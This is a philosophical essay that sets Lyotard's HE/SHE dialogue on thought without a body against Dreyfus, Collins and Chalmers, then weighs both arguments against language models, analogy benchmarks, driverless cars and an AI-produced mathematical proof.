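SHE makes a better argument when she asks about motive. A program withholds its first answer because a programmer arranged it, whereas the translator does so because the nearly right word bothers her. On this reading, a thinker must be able to find its own thoughts unsatisfactory. But that doesn't mean thinking must hurt, since curiosity and delight also start people thinking, and SHE gives no reason to believe that these are always forms of discomfort.

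### Sexual difference and desire

SHE traces the discomfort to the fact that human bodies are sexed. Neither sex is the whole of humanity, and she holds that minds share this incompleteness. She says there is masculinity in women and femininity in men, since otherwise neither could have any idea of the other. The other sex is therefore present in each person but out of direct view, like the unseen side of an object. SHE complains that contemporary society wants to close this gap. Her example is a couple who treat sex as a contract for shared enjoyment and end it at the first sign that something is lacking.

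However, we can fail to see the back of a house without being troubled by it. SHE therefore goes beyond phenomenology to the unconscious. Freud had described how an experience can affect a person without leaving a memory they can recall. SHE suggests that sexual difference affects us in this way, and that it adds a demand to the otherwise neutral experience of seeing only part of things. SHE calls the resulting force desire. SHE also uses it to answer HE's claim about language, arguing that recursive language enables us to go beyond what is in front of us but that we need desire to motivate us to do so.

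HE's machines will therefore have to run on "the irremediable differend of gender" as well as on radiation. "Differend" is Lyotard's term for a conflict that no rule fair to both sides can settle. SHE is tempted to compare sexual difference to the explosion of the Sun, but notes that the explosion would end thought, while sexual difference keeps thought going because thought can never finish with it.

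The claim that sexual difference drives thought is the weakest step in the argument. SHE herself asks how anyone could know whether this difference is so fundamental. Loneliness and the knowledge that we will die also leave people wanting what they can't have, and she does not explain why these could not drive thought just as well.

Roderick grants that Lyotard's language about gender lacks nuance, and proposes that opacity between agents is what matters. If information passed between two agents without loss, they would never misunderstand each other and would not need symbols to convey their experience. Artificial agents would therefore need some opacity, but would not have to reproduce human gender. Roderick finds support in Lyotard's remarks elsewhere in *The Inhuman* on Leibniz's God, whose memory is complete. Nothing new could happen to such a being, so it might know everything without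 ever thinking.

Roderick's proposal is more plausible than SHE's, but it leaves out desire. Two fax machines on a noisy line are opaque to each other, but neither has any desire to understand the other better. Roderick locates the difference only between agents, whereas SHE also locates it within each agent, which is how it can become a desire. His proposal helps explain why thinkers need language, but not why they would start to think.

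### Satisfaction and lack

Dreyfus and SHE agree that thought does not depend on exhaustive search or preset rules, and that it starts from a need nobody could have specified beforehand. They disagree about what happens to that need. Dreyfus's man in love ends with a definite need for one particular woman. Dreyfus describes perception in a similar way, borrowing from Merleau-Ponty the idea of "maximum grasp", the best hold on a thing that our purposes and the situation allow. A visitor to a gallery steps back from a large painting until it makes sense as a whole, and then stops. By contrast, SHE says that all writers hope things will be better at the end, but that this hope is illusory because there is no end.

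They also disagree about habit. Dreyfus admires the expert who no longer follows rules, such as the chess grandmaster for whom the right move "just pops into his or her head". Lyotard's calligrapher doesn't calculate either, but he has to give up the ease that Dreyfus's expert enjoys. SHE might suspect the grandmaster of being too comfortable with what has already been thought. Dreyfus is right about activities such as driving, which requires practised responses, and Lyotard is right about others such as writing poetry, where it helps to distrust the first phrase that comes to mind.

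Dreyfus also makes room for radical change, so the contrast is not absolute. He cites Kierkegaard on changes of concern that nobody could have predicted, and Thomas Kuhn on scientific revolutions, after which scientists no longer agree with their predecessors about what counts as a fact. He concludes that human needs are "never completely determined". Thought can therefore go on indefinitely for Dreyfus too, but through people satisfying some needs and discovering others, whereas SHE relies on one lack that nothing satisfies.

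The two arguments also have different aims. Dreyfus explains why a certain kind of program fails, so a successful program of that kind would count heavily against him. SHE states what a successor to human thought would need. A machine that wrote well without suffering would not refute her, because she has said that good results are not enough. But this also leaves HE with no way to tell whether he has built what she asked for.

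### Two senses of the inhuman

At the end of his chapter on needs, Dreyfus warns that people who think of themselves as digital devices may gradually become like them. He says the danger is "subintelligent human beings", not superintelligent computers. Lyotard has a similar fear, but in his introduction to *The Inhuman* he uses "inhuman" for both the threat and what might resist it.

The threat is what Lyotard calls development, the growth of complexity and efficiency for its own sake. It has no goal, not even human freedom, and its only limit is the death of the Sun. It requires people to save time, and "to go fast is to forget fast". A remnant of childhood might resist it. A small child cannot speak, stand upright or calculate its own advantage, so it lacks most of what adults are proud of as human. Lyotard thinks education never entirely removes this early helplessness and openness. It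 survives in adults' difficulty in conforming to institutions, and in literature, art and philosophy. He calls this remnant inhuman too, because it is like an unknown guest in the mind that disturbs people but also makes them think.

Dreyfus, by contrast, defends the ordinary human ability to be at home in the world. Lyotard would not think this enough, because a competent adult with this ability may serve development very well. But Dreyfus does not rely on a fixed human nature either. He says there is none, which is why he thinks people could come to resemble machines.

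The charge of an extreme humanism that wants human thought to last forever is fairer to the project HE describes than to Lyotard. In the introduction, Lyotard writes that the effort to outlive the Sun puts the survival of complexity above the interests of human beings, and he declines to adopt the theory of development. SHE does not ask HE to preserve human beings as they like to see themselves. Roderick quotes the philosopher Yuk Hui, who distinguishes the nonhuman, such as plants, animals and minerals, from the inhuman, which is what the human is not and never will be, and yet is inside the human. The lack and discomfort that SHE wants the machines to carry are inhuman in this sense.

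## How the two arguments fare against neural networks and language models

Dreyfus and SHE both assume that a thinker comes to understand the world through a body. The sociologist Harry Collins thought that people get most of their understanding by talking to one another. His main example was Madeleine, a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands, but people had read to her all her life and she spoke with unusual intelligence. Guo (2026), in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*, traces the example to Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who wanted to give a symbolic program common sense and took Madeleine as proof that a person could acquire it with hardly any use of a body. Collins was less hopeful about AI than Lenat, but he agreed that a thinker needs very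 little body. He thought that anything able to take in speech, process it and answer could in principle join a community of speakers and learn what they know.

Collins also ran experiments. In one, colour-blind people talked about colour so well that questioners could not tell them from people with normal sight. In another, Collins answered questions about gravitational-wave physics, and experts did not detect that he was an outsider. He had never practised in the field but had spent years talking with physicists who did.

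Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body with an inside and an outside, that it could move through the world, and that she had feelings that let her understand other people's. Sacks's account supports him, since her hands could feel perfectly well. When the nurses began leaving her food slightly out of reach, she grabbed a bagel, and within a year she was modelling heads in clay. But if so little movement is enough, Dreyfus's argument has to depend less on his chapters on bodily skill and more on needs and feelings.

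Collins's evidence has a gap too, because everyone he tested had grown up with a body before learning to talk about things they had not experienced. Guo reports a critic's description of the experiment that would settle the matter but that nobody should perform. It would keep a baby in a sensory-deprivation machine from birth, with Collins's conversation as its only contact with the world. A language model trained only on text comes close to that experiment without hurting anyone, although its training text contains far more language than any child hears and was written by people with bodies.

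The philosopher David Chalmers makes the more general case in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything and cannot form mental images, but proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Nothing in this description seems contradictory, so he looks for a hidden reason why it might be impossible, such as concepts depending on the senses, the surroundings, the body or action. In each case he finds good evidence that some thought depends on these things, but little evidence that all thought must. A pure thinker could not fully grasp redness or dancing, but it could think about numbers, causes and itself. If it could also read and write, it could think about Barack Obama, because other people's use of the name connects it to the man. Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses doesn't show that language models don't think, but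 he does not conclude that they do.

This weakens HE's claim that thought proceeds only by analogy more than it weakens Dreyfus's position, since Dreyfus always allowed that machines could do arithmetic. He asked how a thinker finds what matters in an open situation, and a being that proves theorems about primes never faces such a situation. But Chalmers also cites studies in which researchers gave models trained on text brief further training and then used them to control a body. He suggests that the text had already supplied much of the background that Dreyfus, following Heidegger, thought came from practical involvement.

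### Learning what matters from other people's words

Dreyfus thought better of neural networks than of symbolic AI. In *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, accepted that his main objection of 1972 doesn't apply to networks, because nobody has to supply them with rules or a theory of the subject. But a network still has to treat new cases as similar to old ones, and any two things are similar in some respect. In the 1992 introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus told the story of a network that the army had trained to spot tanks among trees. It seemed to work until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on days with different weather from those without, and that the network had learned to detect shadows. Networks often make this kind of mistake, though the story itself may be a legend.

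The brothers concluded that a network might have to share our needs, emotions and kind of body before it could generalise as we do. Dreyfus thus replaced his objection that machines follow rules with the question of whether they would see the same similarities we do. Guo sees wavering here, and Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, count the 1992 book as a renewed attack, but the position is more consistent than either reading suggests.

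Language models suggest an answer Dreyfus did not foresee. Photographs alone don't show a network which similarities matter to people, but a language model learns to predict human writing, which records them. Like Deep Blue with its store of grandmaster games, the model can draw on skill that nobody put into rules. Suppose a user gives a model the racing form and the obituary of the jockey's mother. The model has no list of facts about jockeys to search. For each word, it calculates how much the other words in the text should affect that word's interpretation. It repeats this through many layers, using connection strengths set partly by training on countless passages about grief and sport. That training has already shaped how the model relates the obituary to the race, much as past experience shaped how Freeman's rabbit perceived the smell of a carrot.

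The user who supplies the obituary has done part of the work by choosing it, so a fairer test adds facts that don't matter. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) includes a problem in which a man picks kiwis over three days and "five of them were a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Adding such sentences lowered the scores of models at the time by up to 65%, which is the sort of failure Dreyfus would have predicted.

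Models have improved greatly since then. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, developed from ones that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly at a single attempt. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question, the five averaged 85.8%. A person who understands a simple question seldom answers it correctly one day and wrongly the next, so the gap gives some support to the view that models understand differently from us. It doesn't support the claim that a machine without our needs can't find what is relevant, because these models usually do.

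### Analogies in a rearranged alphabet

HE and SHE both expected machines to fail at analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested this in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) by giving GPT-3, a model trained only on text, several kinds of analogy problem it had not been trained to solve. In one kind, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of the tests, but did worse than them at matching stories with similar plots.

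Lewis and Mitchell suspected that the model was relying on familiar material, so in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024) they rearranged the alphabet. If M and Q change places, for example, the letter after L is Q, and the answer becomes "i j k q" instead of "i j k m". People still did well on such problems, but the scores of GPT-3 and its successors fell sharply. Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered that the new problems also required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly for unrelated reasons. When they let GPT-4 write and run small programs to do the counting, it solved the problems about as well as people.

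The reply convincingly explains the failure, but a person needs no such help with a short list of letters. The dispute also concerns models that are now several generations old. Kelly and colleagues included structural analogy among the basic abilities they planned to test, but their finished exam has no questions on it, so the exam cannot bring the dispute up to date.

Roderick would say that none of these scores matters, because a language model only associates tokens (the words and fragments of words it processes) and has no concepts behind them. His evidence is the refrigerator and integer examples from ChatGPT 3.5, and a weakness of GPT-4. When researchers asked GPT-4 for the name of Tom Cruise's mother, it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they asked who her son was, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. This shows that the model had not stored one fact that it could use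 in both directions. But the failure is one of recall, since a model can usually reverse the first statement when it appears in the prompt. People who know a poem by heart may also struggle to say which line comes before a given one.

More recent work counts against his general claim but supports a weaker one. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used a tool that separates a network's activity into features, and found features in Google's Gemma models for bodily sensation, inner states and social life. The models therefore represent more about a word than which words appear near it. The study also asked 21 models to list properties of abstract concepts, as psychologists had asked people to do. No model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern above 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and the human ceiling was above 0.9. The models came closer to the human pattern when they rated concepts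 on a scale. They seem to have the information but not to use it when people would, and an analogy depends on which information one uses.

Each of the tests with letters has one expected answer. There is no expected answer for SHE's writer, groping from phrase to phrase, or for a composer judging that a chord is wrong. A high score on the tests shows that a model can find a pattern from a single example and apply it to a new case. This refutes the flat claim that machines can't draw analogies, but the tests don't measure whether a model can tell that an analogy is worth drawing.

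### What text leaves out

If the body contributes something that words do not, a model trained only on words should match people less well on some qualities than on others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and machine ratings of about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The human ratings came from two large surveys in which people judged, for instance, how pleasant a thing is, how strongly they experience it by smell, or how much they use their feet to interact with it. The models agreed best with people on qualities that have little to do with the senses, less well on sensory ones, and least on those concerning movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the visual qualities.

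Merleau-Ponty and Dreyfus would lead one to expect this order, but the study compares ratings rather than abilities, and it used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google models of the same period. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a later finding that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improves a model's other ratings. Models can improve in this way without having bodies, either because they had learned more about the body from text than they showed at first, or because a fairly small sample of human judgements can make up much of the difference.

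Vision remains a weak point even for models trained on images. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with visual perception than with text. One question shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The 73% is a share of the errors on an exam built around known failures, so it doesn't mean that models misread most pictures.

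Some of the models' mistakes look like those of someone who has never handled objects. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more books would fit. The existing gaps have enough room, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash said on all three attempts that there was too little space. The company chose this example because it is striking, but the full results point the same way. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to missing what the picture implied, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. A faint form of the imbalance between logic and pattern recognition that Dreyfus noted in 1972 remains in these systems, although they are built on entirely different principles.

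In one test of spatial reasoning, people did no better than a program without a body. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models about the positions of objects in real scenes after something had moved. People correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2%. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, people scored 71.3% and the model 85.6%. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different selections of questions. People's errors came mainly from failing to update the scene in their minds, despite a lifetime of moving about in space.

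### The computer on wheels

A driverless car has to act on what it perceives and respond to whatever situations arise on the road. Dreyfus said in 1972 that putting a rule-following computer on wheels would not help it. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, relies heavily on neural networks trained on driving, so its success does not refute him on that point. It does count against his later view that a machine would need a detailed model of a body like ours to cope with our world, because the car has no hunger, fear of injury or hands.

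Driving is one of Dreyfus's examples of a skill that rules cannot capture. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to the company's own analysis, which *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company has an interest in the result, and its cars work only in areas it has chosen and prepared for, but these facts do not easily explain a difference this large.

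In the same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. People drive into closed roads too, but few sober drivers would treat a line of police cars as an obstacle to pass. They see at once that somebody wants them to stop, even if they have never seen vehicles arranged that way. The car steered well enough but responded wrongly to a social situation, so its failure is closer to Collins's subject than to Dreyfus's.

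Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, separates three roles a body might play in thinking. Thinking has to run on something physical. It may also have to interact with its surroundings, and it may need an immediate practical grip on them, like that of a hand closing round a cup. A human body fills all three roles, but Wolfendale sees no reason why a single object must fill them all. The car plainly fills the first two. Its safety record suggests that it also has much of the practical grip, with gaps where the meaning of a scene depends on what the people in it are trying to do.

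### A proof and the wish to find one

SHE had asked why machines would ever start thinking if their memory did not trouble them. On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. Turning a globe moves most lines through its centre but leaves the axis in place, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem was whether every operation of a certain kind, on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude constructed an operation that has no such part. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and proof-checking programs accepted a formal version of it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*.

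Nobody had thought of this construction before, so a machine can produce a new thought of some importance. A defender of SHE may answer that mathematics is formal, and that HE had already conceded that logic and mathematics can be done by rules. This is true of checking a proof, where each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. But trying every possible proof would be as hopeless as trying every line of play in checkers. To find a proof, the model needed some sense of which constructions were promising, and no one could have written that sense down as a rule. In Kant's terms, checking a proof calls for determinate judgement, while searching for one looks much more like reflective judgement.

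Mathematics is also a favourable case for minds unlike ours. Wolfendale's example is the problem of turning a sphere inside out without creasing it, though the surface may pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and when Stephen Smale proved that it was mathematically possible, nobody could picture how. Several mathematicians eventually worked out a method, including Bernard Morin, who was blind. Wolfendale concludes that thinkers with very different senses can think about the same object, and expects that AI systems could join them. But Morin made clay models of the stages, so he may have used touch for some of what other people do by sight. The example shows that no particular sense is necessary for such work, but it doesn't show that someone could do it without any senses.

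The defender's better reply is that people chose the problem. Mathematicians posed it, worked on it for decades and cared about the answer. Developers applied the model to it because they wanted a solution, and nothing suggests that the open question had been bothering the model beforehand. Human mathematicians also often work on problems set by others, but they can become dissatisfied with a question, drop it and ask a different one. A model can propose new questions when asked, but to meet SHE's point it would have to return unasked to a matter that everyone else considered closed.

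On the other hand, models that reason at length before answering already do part of what she described. They try an approach, reject it and start again, sometimes many times. Earlier programs did this only where a programmer had told them to. Developers now reward correct results in training, and the model learns when to abandon an approach. Like SHE's translator, it does not accept the nearly right answer, though no one has specified which answers those are.

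None of this shows whether holding back feels like anything to the model. Behaviour can show that a system detects faults in its own work, that it persists, and what it will give up to get a better answer. In people and animals we take such signs, together with cries and complaints, as evidence of feeling, partly because their nervous systems resemble ours and partly because a baby cries without having read about pain. A language model learns from an enormous amount of writing about pain, so it would probably produce convincing complaints whether or not it suffered. Developers can also train it not to complain, so both its complaints and its silence are weak evidence. Better evidence would have to come from the processes inside the model, and interpreting it would require a theory of which processes involve feeling. Philosophers and scientists have not agreed on such a theory even for human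 beings.
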